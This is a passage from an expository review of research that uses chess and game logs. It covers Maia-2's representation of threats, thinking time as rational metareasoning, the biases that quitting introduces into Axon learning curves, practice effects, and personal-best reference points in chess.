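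These results support the second possibility, that Maia-2 at a low rating setting still represents the threat but predicts a move that ignores it. The size of the recovery applies only to the selected positions, where the network already finds the best move at a high rating setting, so it does not mean that a new last layer would make the model a strong player. A last layer trained on one kind of fact usually did worse than the original on positions involving other kinds. All 172 facts can be read off the current board, so the study does not cover planning several moves ahead.

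The study gives no evidence on whether human beginners also see threats and fail to act on them. Maia-2 has one set of weights for all skill levels, and it needs to represent threats in order to predict strong players. Learning to give those representations less weight may then be the easiest way to reproduce beginners' moves. A human beginner has never had to predict a master's moves, and may play the same bad move simply because they don't notice that the queen is under attack. Jiao and colleagues give a similar warning about education, where developers use simulated learners to model what a student knows. Errors like a novice's do not establish that the simulation has a novice's knowledge. To learn whether real beginners notice threats, researchers would have to ask them, for instance by showing them a position and having them point to the pieces under attack before they choose a move.

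## Thinking time in twelve million chess games

Lichess records the time left on each player's clock, so its archive shows how long people thought as well as what they played. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) used those times to test an existing theory of how people ration their thinking, which predicts that they think longer when thinking helps more. Their games come from the same 2019 collection as the first Maia study. Maia's developers wanted to forecast single moves, whereas Russek and colleagues wanted to know whether the theory fits the general pattern of move times.

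### Rational metareasoning

The theory, rational metareasoning, began in artificial intelligence as a way for programs with limited computing time to decide what to compute. It treats each piece of thinking as an action with a benefit and a drawback. Thinking is beneficial only if it leads to a better choice. In chess the main drawback is lost clock time, because seconds spent now are not available for later moves and a player whose clock runs out loses. A rational player keeps thinking only while the expected benefit outweighs the drawback.

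According to the theory, players behave roughly as if they did this calculation before every move. The theory does not assume that they actually do it, which would itself take time. They may instead follow rules of thumb.

Most earlier tests used simple laboratory tasks. Experimenters varied the rewards and assumed some penalty for effort, and participants seldom practised enough to become experts. In chess, the benefit of thinking varies between positions, researchers can roughly estimate from game results how much lost time hurts a player's chances, and players range from beginners to masters.

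### Measuring the benefit with an engine

To test the prediction, Russek and colleagues used Stockfish to measure how much a player could gain by thinking in each position. Stockfish evaluates a position quickly with a neural network, then refines the evaluation by searching through possible continuations. At search depth 1 it hardly looks beyond the move itself, and at depth 15 it plays above grandmaster level. They used the depth-1 choice as a stand-in for a player's first impression and treated the depth-15 evaluation as correct.

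Stockfish evaluates positions in units of a pawn. These evaluations are awkward to average, because losing three pawns' worth of advantage decides an even game but hardly matters to a player who is far ahead. The researchers therefore used the results of real games to convert each evaluation into a probability of winning, from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

Suppose a player has three sensible moves in an invented position:

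| Move | Value after shallow search | Value after deep search |
|---|---|---|
| Take a pawn with the knight | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Castle | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Bring the bishop back | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The shallow search picks the knight move, which wins a pawn. The deep search finds that the opponent can then trap the knight, and prefers the bishop move. The benefit of computation is the difference between these two moves, both valued by the deep search:

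benefit = 0.58 − 0.35 = 0.23

A player who chooses the move that looks best at first gives up 23 percentage points of winning chances. If the deep search had also ranked the knight move first, thinking longer would have had no benefit, however much the move's value had changed.

Stockfish is only a rough model of a human player, so Russek and colleagues checked that, on the whole, players' moves changed in the way the measure implies when they took longer or had more time. They also repeated the analysis with other engines and other ways of choosing and valuing moves, and the main results held.

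The deep evaluation also assumes that the player will follow up correctly. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), a thesis on how to value thinking, gives the example of a player short of time who ignores a complicated move because they will not have time to work through its consequences. An attack worth 0.3 by Stockfish's evaluation may be worth nothing to a beginner who would make a mistake two moves later. The measure therefore probably overstates what weaker players can gain from thinking.

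### How move times varied

The main analysis covers 519 million moves from 12.49 million games. Like the Maia tests, it leaves out the opening, here roughly the first seven moves by each side. It also omits moves after about the thirty-eighth. The games come from 11 time controls, the rules that set how much time each player gets. The fastest gives each player 60 seconds for the whole game, and the slowest gives 30 minutes plus 20 seconds after every move. Almost 3 million of the games used the ten-minute control, but only about a thousand used the slowest.

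In all 11 time controls, players took longer over moves where the benefit of computation was higher. When the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, the average move took about 0.67 seconds longer in one-minute games and about 6.7 seconds longer in ten-minute games. The ten-minute increase is large, since a player who spreads ten minutes evenly over 40 moves has 15 seconds for each. Thinking time rose most steeply when the benefit was near zero and levelled off as the benefit grew.

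Every p-value was below 10⁻⁵⁰, but with 519 million moves, the sizes of the differences are more informative than the p-values. The p-value calculation also treats moves by the same person as independent after adjusting for Elo rating, because a model with separate effects for each player was too slow to compute.

Russek and colleagues also calculated, for each player in each game, the rank correlation between move time and benefit. This compares a player's moves only with that player's other moves in the same game, so the result cannot come from some players being habitually slower than others. The average correlations were small, mostly between about 0.07 and 0.2. Both findings can be true because the time spent on a single move also depends on much else, including distraction, and averaging over millions of moves removes that noise.

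The correlations were higher for stronger players in every time control, though the researchers call the difference modest. They interpret it to mean that part of chess skill is knowing when to think. The difference could also arise if depth-1 Stockfish resembles a strong player's first impression more than a weak player's. To test this, they replaced the depth-1 move with the prediction of a model trained on weaker players' games, and the pattern remained. That check doesn't address whether players can find the better move by thinking longer. If beginners often can't, moving quickly may be sensible for them even when the measured benefit of thinking is high.

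### What players can know in advance

The benefit of computation is known only after the deep search, so Russek and colleagues estimated an expected benefit. They assumed that before thinking, a player has a rough value for each move and some idea of how far that value might be wrong. The expected benefit is the average gain over all the ways the thinking could turn out.

Suppose a player sees two candidate moves that at first look worth 0.55 and 0.54, and the error in each value has a standard deviation of 0.10. Thinking might well reverse their order, and its expected benefit is about 0.05. If the second move looked worth only 0.25, a reversal would be very unlikely and the expected benefit would be about 0.001. In either position, the actual benefit is zero if thinking confirms the first choice.

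Expected benefit fitted move times better than actual benefit. Even in positions where the actual benefit was zero, players took longer when the expected benefit was higher. The theory predicts this for people who can't know the answer in advance.

But the estimate uses information a player could not have. For each move, the researchers set the typical error equal to the difference between its shallow and deep values. In the earlier example, this assumes the player knows that the knight move's value could easily be wrong by 0.27, a figure that depends on the deep search. Russek and colleagues describe the method as a step towards removing this kind of advance knowledge. A stricter version would have to predict the error from features visible on the board.

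### The cost of a second

Laboratory studies often assume that time has a constant price, so that twice the benefit justifies twice the thinking. In chess, ten seconds cost little with five minutes left and may lose the game with twelve seconds left. Russek and colleagues considered a cost that depends on the share of the remaining time that a player uses. With T seconds left, the cost of thinking for t seconds is

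cost = a × (t/T)^b

where a and b are constants and b is greater than 1. Setting the cost equal to the benefit gives the longest think worth having:

longest worthwhile think = T × (benefit/a)^(1/b)

With invented values of a = 0.4 and b = 2, a player with 60 seconds left should spend at most 15 seconds for a benefit of 0.025 and 30 seconds for a benefit of 0.1. Four times the benefit justifies only twice the time, so the curve flattens as it does in the data. With 30 seconds left, both limits halve.

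The researchers then used game results to estimate how much using clock time lowers a player's chance of winning. They grouped moves by time left and by the value of the position, and counted how often the player to move went on to win. This win rate fell as the clock ran down. Doubling the time spent more than doubled the drop, and the drop was larger for players with less time left.

The researchers used these costs to calculate how long an ideal player would think at each time control. The ideal times followed the same flattening curve as the real ones and, like them, were longer in games with more starting time or more time added per move. The comparison tests only the shape of the curves, because to get times in seconds the researchers had to multiply Stockfish's computing time by a scaling factor, which they set to 20,000.

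Ideal players speed up steadily as their time runs down, whereas real players were slowest in the middle of their allowance, and the time left affected their speed less. Real players also moved at different speeds in different time controls, even when the time left, the position's value and the benefit of thinking were the same. The researchers suggest that players may learn a typical pace for each time control and reuse it.

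The estimate of how much having less time lowers a player's chance of winning may also be confounded. Suppose two players are in equally good positions, one with 20 seconds left and the other with 90. The first may have used more time because the position was confusing, and might have won less often even with more time left. The estimate would then be too high. The researchers removed one such problem by using only moves where the opponent still had plenty of time.

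*A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2023) tests rational inattention, an economic theory in which people make mistakes but divide their attention optimally. If the theory holds, the last second spent on a move should help a player as much as having one second less on the clock hurts. Howard used Lichess games from April 2017, played at seven time controls from 15 seconds to 15 minutes. To estimate how much extra time helps, Howard compared similar moves across time controls instead of relying on how long players chose to think. For the best players, the data did not reject the hypothesis that the help and the harm were equal. Weaker players spent too long on their moves, as did players who were already short of time.

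When the clock runs low, Lichess beeps and changes the clock's colour. Howard found that players moved faster and made larger mistakes on average after this warning, and that weaker players reacted more strongly. The time left was already on the screen, so a player tracking it properly should hardly have reacted. Players can therefore adjust their thinking time to its benefits and downsides, as Russek and colleagues found, but by the wrong amount.

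### What else varies with the benefit

Russek and colleagues did not assign positions to players, and positions where thinking helps more differ from others in many ways. They tend to be tense, with pieces under attack and several captures available. Players take longer to look through more options, whether or not the search improves their move. The researchers mention Hick's law, the finding that reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of choices, as another possible reason for the flattening curve. They prefer to explain it by the clock time that thinking uses up, because this also explains the differences between time controls.

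In the blog *Science of Chess*, the vision scientist NDpatzer suggests another explanation for the curve. Under Weber's law, people notice a small difference between weak stimuli more easily than the same difference between strong ones, and players may sense the benefit of thinking in a similar way. Forced replies may also contribute. When one side captures a piece, the other can often recapture, which both searches recommend and most people do at once. The benefit of thinking is zero for such moves and players spend very little time on them, so they could produce much of the steep rise at the start of the curve.

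Several of these factors also matter in professional chess. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, analysed 80,359 moves from 1,592 tournament games, comparing each player's moves within a single game. Players thought about six seconds longer for every extra minute on the clock. They also took longer in more complex positions, whether complexity was measured by the number of positions Stockfish had to examine to reach a fixed depth or by the number of legal moves. When the best move was a full pawn better than the second best, players moved about 34 seconds faster than when the two were equal.

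The main regressions of Russek and colleagues adjust for rating and time control but not for the number of legal moves, the tension on the board or the opponent's thinking time. Omitting the opponent's time could bias the result in either direction. If a complicated position makes the opponent think for a minute, the player can use that minute to plan a reply and then answer quickly. The recorded time then understates the player's thinking in the positions where thinking is most useful, which would weaken the measured relation between thinking time and the usefulness of thinking. But the player may also take an opponent's long pause as a sign that the position is important and think longer too, which could strengthen it.

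Adjusting for every variable would not settle how sensitive players are to the benefit of thinking longer. If players count the available captures to judge whether thinking longer will help, an analysis that holds captures constant would remove the sensitivity it was meant to detect. If captures slow players down only because there is more to look at, leaving them out of the analysis makes players seem more sensitive than they are.

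Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, avoided part of this problem by keeping the board the same. They searched games from 2022 and 2023 for positions that recur often after the thirtieth ply (a ply is one player's move), and chose one where the benefit of thinking was zero and one where it was about 0.15. Each had more than 12,000 recorded moves. Players in slower games took longer over both positions, but the increase was much larger in the one with the higher benefit. Their moves were also better in that position, but not in the other.

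Comparing time controls in the same position holds the number of legal moves constant, but any differences could still come from the kind of people who choose slower games. With only two positions, any other difference between the boards could explain why players thought longer in one of them. A position that occurs thousands of times after fifteen moves by each side may also belong to a well-known opening that some players have studied.

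### Longer thinking and worse moves

The professionals tended to play worse moves when they took longer. Each extra minute was associated with a 2.3 percentage point lower chance of playing Stockfish's first choice, or 1.6 points after adjusting for time left, complexity and the gap between the two best moves. The published version of the work, *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2026), again found that slower decisions were worse when the same player faced the same opponent.

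This does not mean that thinking makes moves worse. Players decide when to stop thinking, and they stop early when a good move is obvious. Long thinking times therefore come disproportionately from positions the player found hard, including some whose difficulty the engine's measures miss. Howard found that moves improved when a longer time control gave players more time, and Kuperwajs and colleagues found the same in the position where thinking helped.

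Sunde and colleagues explain their result with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about the options until it is strong enough to decide. When the evidence is weaker, choices take longer and are more often wrong. The same process could produce much of what Russek and colleagues found, because a player whose first impression is wrong needs time to find out why and look for another move. On this account, players think until they feel sure and need not recognise in advance that a position deserves more thought.

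### Sensitivity or habit

Players might also have learned to pause whenever a position looks sharp, for example when a king is exposed or several pieces are under attack. Thinking longer usually helps in sharp positions, so this habit would produce the same overall relation. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020), which also compares human moves with an engine's, suggests that experts quickly and intuitively recognise the critical positions that need longer thought.

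Russek and colleagues say they tested what players' use of time achieves, and leave to later work whether players estimate the benefit of further thinking or follow rules of thumb that have a similar effect. People may even come to behave as the theory predicts by learning a habit. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), people seem to learn from features of the task how useful further thinking will be.

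The two explanations make different predictions when how sharp a position looks does not match how much thinking would help. A player who only has a habit of pausing in sharp positions will pause even when one reply is plainly best, and will play quickly in a quiet position where a natural move loses. A player who is sensitive to the value of thinking should do better in both cases, to the extent that the board gives any clue. Researchers could look for such positions in the Lichess archive, matching them on the number of legal moves and captures so that only the expected benefit differs. The finding about positions with zero actual benefit does not distinguish between the explanations, because a position with several closely matched and uncertain moves often looks sharp as well.

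An experiment could change the value of thinking without changing how positions look. Researchers could give players a long series of positions in which the sharp-looking ones have an easy answer and the quiet ones need careful thought, with a clock that penalises wasted time. Players who respond to the value of thinking should gradually shift their time to the quiet positions, while those who pause at sharp positions out of habit would keep doing so, even after hundreds of positions in which pausing gained them nothing.

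## Practice, rest and quitting in the game Axon

The chess studies above took each player's skill as given. Psychologists also use game logs to study how skill grows, which requires records that start with a player's first attempt. Axon, a small browser game from 2012, provides such records for more than 850,000 machines. Players who took breaks later scored higher, and researchers disagree about why.

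The studio Preloaded made Axon for the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. The player grows a neuron by clicking on nearby points. Only points inside a circle are within reach, and the circle shrinks rapidly after every connection. Rival neurons compete for the same points. The score is the total length of the neuron's branches. Bonuses called power-ups can boost the score, which adds some luck. The game demands fast perception and clicking but little planning.

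Tracking code in the game recorded each machine's identity and the score, date and time of every play. Stafford and Dewar (2014) downloaded two months of these records, covering 854,064 machine identities, and treated each identity as one player, which is only roughly true. The most common number of plays was one. Only 45,672 identities, about 5%, had more than nine plays, and 21,575 had more than fourteen, so the findings on learning describe a small minority who kept playing.

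### Practice, rest and variability

Average scores rose with each play up to about the hundredth, after which too few players remained to show a clear pattern. Stafford and Dewar sorted the players with more than nine plays into five groups by their highest score. The higher-scoring groups were ahead from the first plays and improved faster. The researchers contrasted this with popular accounts of expertise that play down talent.

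Sorting players by highest score would give the top group an early lead even if all players were identical. A lucky score is as likely to come in the first game as in any other, so this sorting raises the top group's average on every attempt. But the early lead remained when the researchers sorted players by their twentieth attempt alone, which early luck does not affect. So players did differ from the start, whether through talent, a better mouse or years of playing similar games.

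To study rest, Stafford and Dewar compared players who fitted their first ten plays into 24 hours with players who spread them over a longer time. Among players with more than fourteen plays, the best score on plays 11 to 15 averaged 47,264 for those who spread their plays out and 44,050 for the others. The gap is about as large as the gain from five more plays at that stage, but it is small compared with the differences between players (0.11 standard deviations, a measure called Cohen's d). If the scores followed a bell curve, a random player who spread their plays out would beat a random player who didn't about 53% of the time.

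Laboratory experiments had long shown that people learn more from practice with breaks than from the same amount in one sitting, so the direction of the effect was expected. Stafford and Dewar also compared players with similar first scores, all of whom played their first six games within two hours. Some of them then left a gap of at least six hours before their fifteenth game. The two groups' learning curves were similar at first and separated at about the time of the gap.

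A player can explore by trying other tactics instead of sticking with those that have worked best so far. Exploring lowers scores at first but may raise them later. Finally, Stafford and Dewar took the variance of a player's first five scores as a sign of exploring. Players whose early scores varied more tended to score higher on average in plays 6 to 10, with a rank correlation of 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

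Stafford and Dewar doubted that low scores in themselves make people better, and suggested that a bad game may prompt a player to change tactics. They wrote that a real test of cause and effect would involve making some players explore and seeing how their later scores changed.

### Stopping on a high score

In *On Quitting*, Agarwal, Burghardt and Lerman (2017) reanalysed the same records but divided each player's games into sessions separated by breaks of two hours or more. To avoid Simpson's paradox, they also sorted players into four equal groups by initial skill, measured as the median score of each player's first three games.

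Average scores rose during a session in all four groups. Some of the rise in the lowest group would occur without learning, because a few unlucky early games can put a player there, and their later games are usually less unlucky. The same effect should lower the top group's scores, but those rose too, so practice probably helps.

In sessions of every length from 4 to 15 games, the average score jumped to an abnormally high level on the last game. Apart from that game, the curves for sessions of different lengths overlapped. Agarwal and colleagues traced the jump to the decision to stop. Players were more likely to end a session when they had just beaten their previous score by 10,000 to 15,000 points. After a drop in score, the size of the drop made little difference to whether they stopped.

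Quitting after a high score can make players appear to learn. In an invented game, every score is 0 or 100 with equal chance, whatever the player does, so nobody can improve. Each player quits for good the first time they score 100. Of 1,000 players, about 500 score 100 in their first game and leave, about 250 leave after their second, and so on.

| Games played | Players | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 |
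|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 100 | | | |
| 2 | 250 | 0 | 100 | | |
| 3 | 125 | 0 | 0 | 100 | |
| 4 or more | 125 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Average of all still playing | | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A plot of the players with exactly three games shows two scores of 0 and then a jump to 100. Every group with a fixed number of games has the same jump at the end, although nobody got better. The average score of everyone still playing stays at 50, because players quit based on their past scores and each new score is independent of those.

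Excluding people who played only a few games, a common way of cleaning data, brings the false learning back. If a researcher keeps only players of the invented game with at least three games, their average scores on the first three are 0, 0 and 50, because anyone who scored 100 earlier has quit. Stafford and Dewar's rule of more than nine plays creates the same bias, but far more weakly, because real players are more likely to quit after a high score but don't always do so. Their learning curves may therefore be somewhat too steep. Quitting after high scores doesn't explain the whole rise, though, because scores in Axon climb even before a player's last game, while in the invented game they stay flat until then.

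Neither of the later papers on Axon discussed below cites the reanalysis. The nearest thing to a reply is a post on Stafford's university website (Stafford, 2018), which reports work with a visiting student, Dagmar Adamcová. They split the players by the exact number of games each had played, as in the table, and found the same leap at the end. Adamcová predicted quitting better using the ratio of a player's latest score to their previous best. Stafford's theory is that players are "quitting while they are ahead". The post does not return to the question of rest.

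Under that theory, players quit because they got a high score. But a high score in Axon means a long neuron, which probably takes longer to grow, so some players may stop because they have run out of time. The game's makers could separate the two explanations by giving randomly chosen players extra power-ups, some that raise the score and some that only prolong the game. Agarwal and colleagues ask whether designers should avoid features that satisfy players and so lead them to quit, and say that only controlled experiments can answer this.

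They also report that successful players were less likely to quit after a drop in score, and connect this with grit, psychologists' term for perseverance. They measured success as the median of a player's three best scores after the first three games, but treated players with fewer than seven games slightly differently.

This measure favours people who play a lot. If scores were random numbers between 0 and 100, the second best of three games would average 50, the second best of ten 82, and the second best of fifty 96. Someone who doesn't mind a bad score plays more games and so gets better scores, without being any better at Axon. Agarwal and colleagues say that successful players do not simply play longer, but a fairer test would score every player on the same number of games.

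Agarwal and colleagues trained a model on 90% of the data to predict whether a player would next do worse, do better, do much better or quit, then tested it on the rest. Its average AUC was about 0.64. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen case where an outcome occurred above one where it didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Score changes carry some information about what a player does next, but a player's choice to stop depends mostly on things the log does not record.

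### Whether quitting explains the benefit of rest

Agarwal and colleagues argue that the leap, the unusually high score that tends to end a session, partly explains why rested players scored higher. Players who spread their first ten games over more than a day probably played several sessions, while those who played them all within a day may have had just one. The first group's average would then include more of these high final scores.

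The argument needs another step, because Stafford and Dewar measured plays 11 to 15, after the rest, rather than the ten games that defined the groups. In the invented game, past scores do not affect the next score, so a break between games 1 and 10 would not change the average on game 11.

The habit can still create a difference because the analysis includes only players with more than fourteen plays. Suppose the invented game has two kinds of player. Both stop when they score 100, but returners come back two days later and one-timers never do. Nearly all returners reach game 15, and they almost always have a long break among their first ten games. Their best score on games 11 to 15 is 100 unless all five are 0, which gives an average of 97. A one-timer reaches game 15 only by scoring 0 in each of the first fourteen, so the average best score for the few who do is 50. Resting therefore appears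 to add 47 points, even though nothing a player does affects the score.

Real players are much less extreme, but the difference to be explained is only 0.11 standard deviations. Agarwal and colleagues say the quitting habit "partly" explains it, but they did not estimate how much. Anyone could check with the public data by comparing the groups on game 11 alone and including every player who reached it, since later decisions to quit would then not affect who is counted.

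The quitting habit is a more direct threat to the comparison of players with similar first scores. Everyone in the gap group ended a session between games 6 and 15, while the others played through. High scores in the last game before the break would therefore raise the gap group's curve where the two curves separated. They could not raise it in games 16 to 20, so a lead that lasted into those games would be better evidence that rest helps.

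Another, simpler explanation is that players who return to a browser game the next day probably like it more than those who don't, and may try harder or have more talent for it. Matching players on their first score removes only a little of this difference, because a single score is a poor measure of skill in a game with so much luck.

### What a shuffling test rules out

Stafford and Dewar tested whether chance could explain their results by building artificial datasets in which each player kept the same number of games but every score was drawn at random from the pool of all players' scores. In 95% of these datasets, the correlation between early variability and later scores fell between −0.009 and 0.009, compared with 0.59 in the real data. They concluded that the correlation was not simply a result of how scores are distributed.

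This conclusion is correct but weaker than it looks. Drawing from a common pool removes any effect of practice, but it also removes every lasting difference between players. The correlation in the real data could therefore differ from the one in the artificial data just because some people are better at Axon than others, which is not in dispute.

A second invented game shows how ability alone can produce the correlation. Each score is either half or one and a half times the player's ability, with equal chance. A weak player with ability 10,000 scores 5,000 or 15,000, and a strong one with ability 40,000 scores 20,000 or 60,000. The strong player's scores vary four times as much, and their later average is four times as high. Early variability would predict later scores very well, although no player explores or improves. Shuffling scores across players removes the relation.

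Axon's scores may well behave like this, since a small number are far higher than the rest. A more informative test would shuffle each player's scores only among that player's own games, which would preserve the differences between strong and weak players but randomise the order of each player's games. If the correlation stayed near 0.59, variability in the early games would have no special importance. Evidence from another game points the same way. *Maximizing the potential of digital games for understanding skill acquisition* (Stafford and Vaci, 2022) describes a study of a major online game in which players who explored more started out better on average but did not learn faster.

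Stafford and Dewar used the same kind of shuffling to study rest. The players with the highest best scores also had the longest time between their first and last games, and this link was stronger than in the shuffled data. Rest could explain it, but so could ability, if people who are good at a game keep playing it for weeks.

Agarwal and colleagues instead shuffled the order of games within each session. Scores then no longer rose during a session, which they took as a sign that their grouping had dealt with Simpson's paradox. The test does show that the rise depends on the order of the games and is not produced by a changing mix of players. But the first invented game would pass it too. After shuffling, a session of 0, 0 and 100 averages 33 in every position, so the rise disappears even though nobody learned anything. Order matters both when players improve and when they choose when to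 stop.

### Sleep and short breaks

Many laboratory experiments have found that a skill improves more over a break that includes a night's sleep than over an equally long break without one. *Testing sleep consolidation in skill learning* (Stafford and Haasnoot, 2017) looked for this effect in Axon using a longer run of data, from March 2012 to February 2015. The data covered about 1.2 million players, of whom 26,291 had played at least 15 games and had usable information on time and place.

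The log recorded a rough location, and from the longitude the researchers estimated each player's local time. They then sorted people by the gaps in their first 15 games:

- 9,388 never paused for as long as 15 minutes.
- 761 had a single gap of 7 to 12 hours that ended between 5 a.m. and noon, and so probably contained a night's sleep.
- 423 had a single gap of the same length that ended between 5 p.m. and midnight, and so probably did not.
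- 15,719 fitted none of these patterns.

Both groups with a long gap scored higher than the players who never paused. Sleep brought no further benefit, and the daytime group scored about 670 points higher than the sleep group. The test of that difference compared 15 pairs of averages, one for each attempt. These pairs are not independent because the attempts come from the same people, so the result is less certain than its p-value of 0.014 implies.

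A habit of stopping on a high score should bias the comparison of sleep with daytime gaps less than the comparison of rest with no rest, because everyone in the sleep and daytime groups took one long break and the habit should affect both groups about equally. Differences in who plays when could still bias the comparison. People who play at eight in the morning and eight in the evening may have different jobs and ages from those who play late at night and again after breakfast. Stafford and Haasnoot suggest that players may also rest when they need to, which would hide a benefit that appears when an experimenter sets the timetable.

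Stafford and Haasnoot also measured how scores on plays 11 to 15 varied with the total length of the gaps between the first ten. Scores rose with total gap length only up to 15 minutes. A benefit that arrives so quickly is hard to reconcile with the brain strengthening a memory overnight. Recovery from tired hands and attention fits better, though they point out that the curves in the 2014 study separated in a way that looks like more than relief from fatigue. Players' habit of quitting after a satisfying score would complicate both explanations, since those who never paused are the least likely to have had such a score.

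Whatever the cause, the gap was equivalent to tripling practice, as measured by comparing plays 1 to 5 with plays 11 to 15. Differences in initial performance were far larger than either.

### One learning curve per player

Stafford and Vaci argue that researchers should stop relying on averages over thousands of players and fit a curve to each one. One common formula is

score on play t = u − a × t^(−c)

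where u is the level the player approaches in the end, a is how far below it they start and c is how quickly they close the distance. With u = 50,000, a = 30,000 and c = 0.5, a player scores 20,000 on the first play, 35,000 on the fourth, 42,500 on the sixteenth and 47,000 on the hundredth.

The separate numbers help distinguish between possible causes. If resting speeds up learning, c should be higher in people who rest. If people who rest are just better players, u should be higher, but c need not be. An average curve mixes these effects together and hides individual players' plateaus and sudden jumps.

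Quitting still distorts individual learning curves. In the first invented game, a player's scores might be 0, 0, 0 and 100, and any formula fitted to them would show a late burst of progress. Researchers have to model both when people quit and how they learn, as a study of the game four-in-a-row does.

Stafford and Vaci also point out that players in these logs decide for themselves when to rest and how much to explore, so the logs cannot show whether making people rest would have the same effect. They find it surprising that a field inspired by experiments has run so few of its own. They cite two studies that did run experiments, one comparing intervals between practice and one comparing types of break.

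### Which kinds of chess practice go with improvement

Later studies examined the question in chess, where practice can take several forms. Psychologists use the term deliberate practice for structured activities designed specifically to improve performance, such as solving puzzles or reviewing one's mistakes. They have long disagreed about how much it matters. *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*, a 2014 meta-analysis, found that it explained 26% of the variation in performance in games.

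*Not All Practice Is Created Equal* (*Psychological Science*, 2026) follows 44,213 Chess.com players using time-stamped records of their activities and ratings. They spent more than 90% of their time playing games. An hour of activities resembling deliberate practice was associated with 3.61 times as much rating improvement as an hour of playing.

The study improves greatly on much earlier work, which relied on players' memories of how much they had trained. But the players chose their own activities. Someone who starts doing puzzles may also have joined a club, bought a book or decided to take chess seriously that month, and none of this is in the log. Following the same people over time can control for fixed differences between players, such as talent, but not for a burst of enthusiasm that leads to both the puzzles and the improvement.

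Even if the whole figure were causal, it would not mean that players should replace their games with study. These players studied little, and the first hour of study may help more than the tenth. They also used their games to apply what they had learned.

Rest was a weak predictor of skill growth in a 2025 study by Meireles, Mendes-Neves and Mendes-Moreira, *Practice Structure Predicts Skill Growth in Online Chess*. They began with 499,966 Lichess players from 2013 to 2015 and kept those who had played at least 45 rated classical games in some quarter. They then drew a random sample of 25,000 and kept the 826 who had stayed active for 18 months. They called the top 25% of these, by a measure of rating growth, fast learners.

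Two models could barely identify the fast learners (AUCs of 0.58 and 0.61) from how often people played, how they spaced their sessions and how evenly they were matched with their opponents. When Meireles and colleagues added measures of how people played, mainly how quickly they reached a winning position, one model's AUC rose to 0.78, while the other's was 0.59.

The improvement is probably weak evidence about learning. Players who reach winning positions quickly are strong, and the growth measure gives extra credit for high ratings because they are harder to raise further. The model may therefore be detecting strength. The weak result for spacing is also hard to interpret, because requiring 18 months of steady activity excludes nearly everyone who practised irregularly.

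It is easy to read causes into such data, as one student project did. According to a Chess.com article by TarjeiJS, *New Study Reveals How To Best Improve On Chess.com*, Stanford students analysed 96,000 users of the site and found that beginners with a paid subscription gained 49 more rating points than beginners without one. The students concluded "confidently" that subscribing results in improvement. But people who pay for chess lessons are likely to be keener than people who don't, and would probably have improved faster anyway.

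Chess.com could find out by offering a free subscription to a random half of its new members. It would then have to compare everyone who received the offer, whether or not they used it, with everyone who did not receive it, because comparing users with non-users would reintroduce the difference in keenness.

### Changing the game for some players

Researchers can run experiments inside commercial games. Vaci, in *Beyond Big Data*, describes one in Zool Redimensioned, a remake of a 1992 game in which a ninja runs and jumps through a series of worlds. Working with a game academy in Sheffield, the researchers used the screen and controller to warn some players to be careful when the ninja was down to the last bar of health.

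Players with the warning noticed it, since they pressed more buttons per second while in danger. The warning made no significant difference to how often they died or how many points they scored, but they were less likely to give up after a "game over", which sends a player back to the start of a world.

The researchers decided who saw the warning, so keener players could not choose to see it. This makes its effect on quitting much easier to interpret than anything in the Axon log. Vaci suggests that the warning made losing less frustrating, but the experiment does not establish this, since a warning may also make players see a loss as their own fault and therefore avoidable next time.

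The result on skill is harder to interpret because the warning changed who stayed. Players who would have left in frustration were probably worse than average, and more of them stayed in the group with the warning. Although random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, the warning group would then contain more weak players in later levels, which could hide a real improvement in skill.

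This problem would be worse in an experiment on rest in a game like Axon, because some of the players told to come back the next day would never return. The researchers could stop everyone after the same number of games, whatever their score, and assign half to a break of a day and half to a break of a few minutes. If they paid everyone to play five more games, most would come back, and the researchers could count the few in each group who didn't and compare the numbers.

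## Chess players who stop after a personal best

Players of Axon tended to end a session after a high score, but researchers could not tell from the log whether the score made them stop. Chess allows a more precise test, because a player sets a record by passing an exact number, their previous best rating. Anderson and Green (2018), in *Personal bests as reference points*, examined 133 million games played by 70,000 people on the Free Internet Chess Server. They concluded that players try harder when they are just below their best rating and are more likely to stop once they have passed it.

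### Reference points and loss aversion

A reference point is a level against which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss. Loss aversion means losses matter more to people than gains of the same size. In *Personal bests*, a University of Toronto article about the research, Anderson gives the example of someone whose best is 28 push-ups and who feels much happier with 29 than with 27, although the two are very close.

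Anderson and Green express this idea as a formula for how much a player values a rating of x when their earlier best is θ:

value = x + ε if x is above θ
value = x if x is equal to θ or below it

Here ε is a bonus for being above the old best. Suppose the old best is 1600 and the bonus is worth 5 rating points. Against an equal opponent, a win adds 8 points and a loss subtracts 8, as is typical on this server.

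| Rating now | Value now | Value after a win | Value after a loss | Average change from one more game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1500 | 1508 | 1492 | 0 |
| 1596 | 1596 | 1609 | 1588 | +2.5 |
| 1604 | 1609 | 1617 | 1596 | −2.5 |

A player who values the enjoyment of a game, minus the effort, at 1 point will keep playing at 1500 and 1596 but stop at 1604. The formula predicts that players are more eager to continue just below their best and that quitting rises sharply just above it. It also predicts more effort near the best, where a game's result makes a difference of 21 points instead of 16.

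The more familiar version of loss aversion has no bonus and instead gives extra weight to points below the reference point, for example by counting them double. One more game would then lower the player's value by an average of 2 points at both 1596 and 1604, so the quitting rate would not jump at the old best. A sudden jump is therefore evidence that people value holding a record, which differs slightly from losses hurting more than gains please. Anderson and Green call it loss aversion because a player who drops back below the old best loses the bonus.

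### Quitting just above the old best

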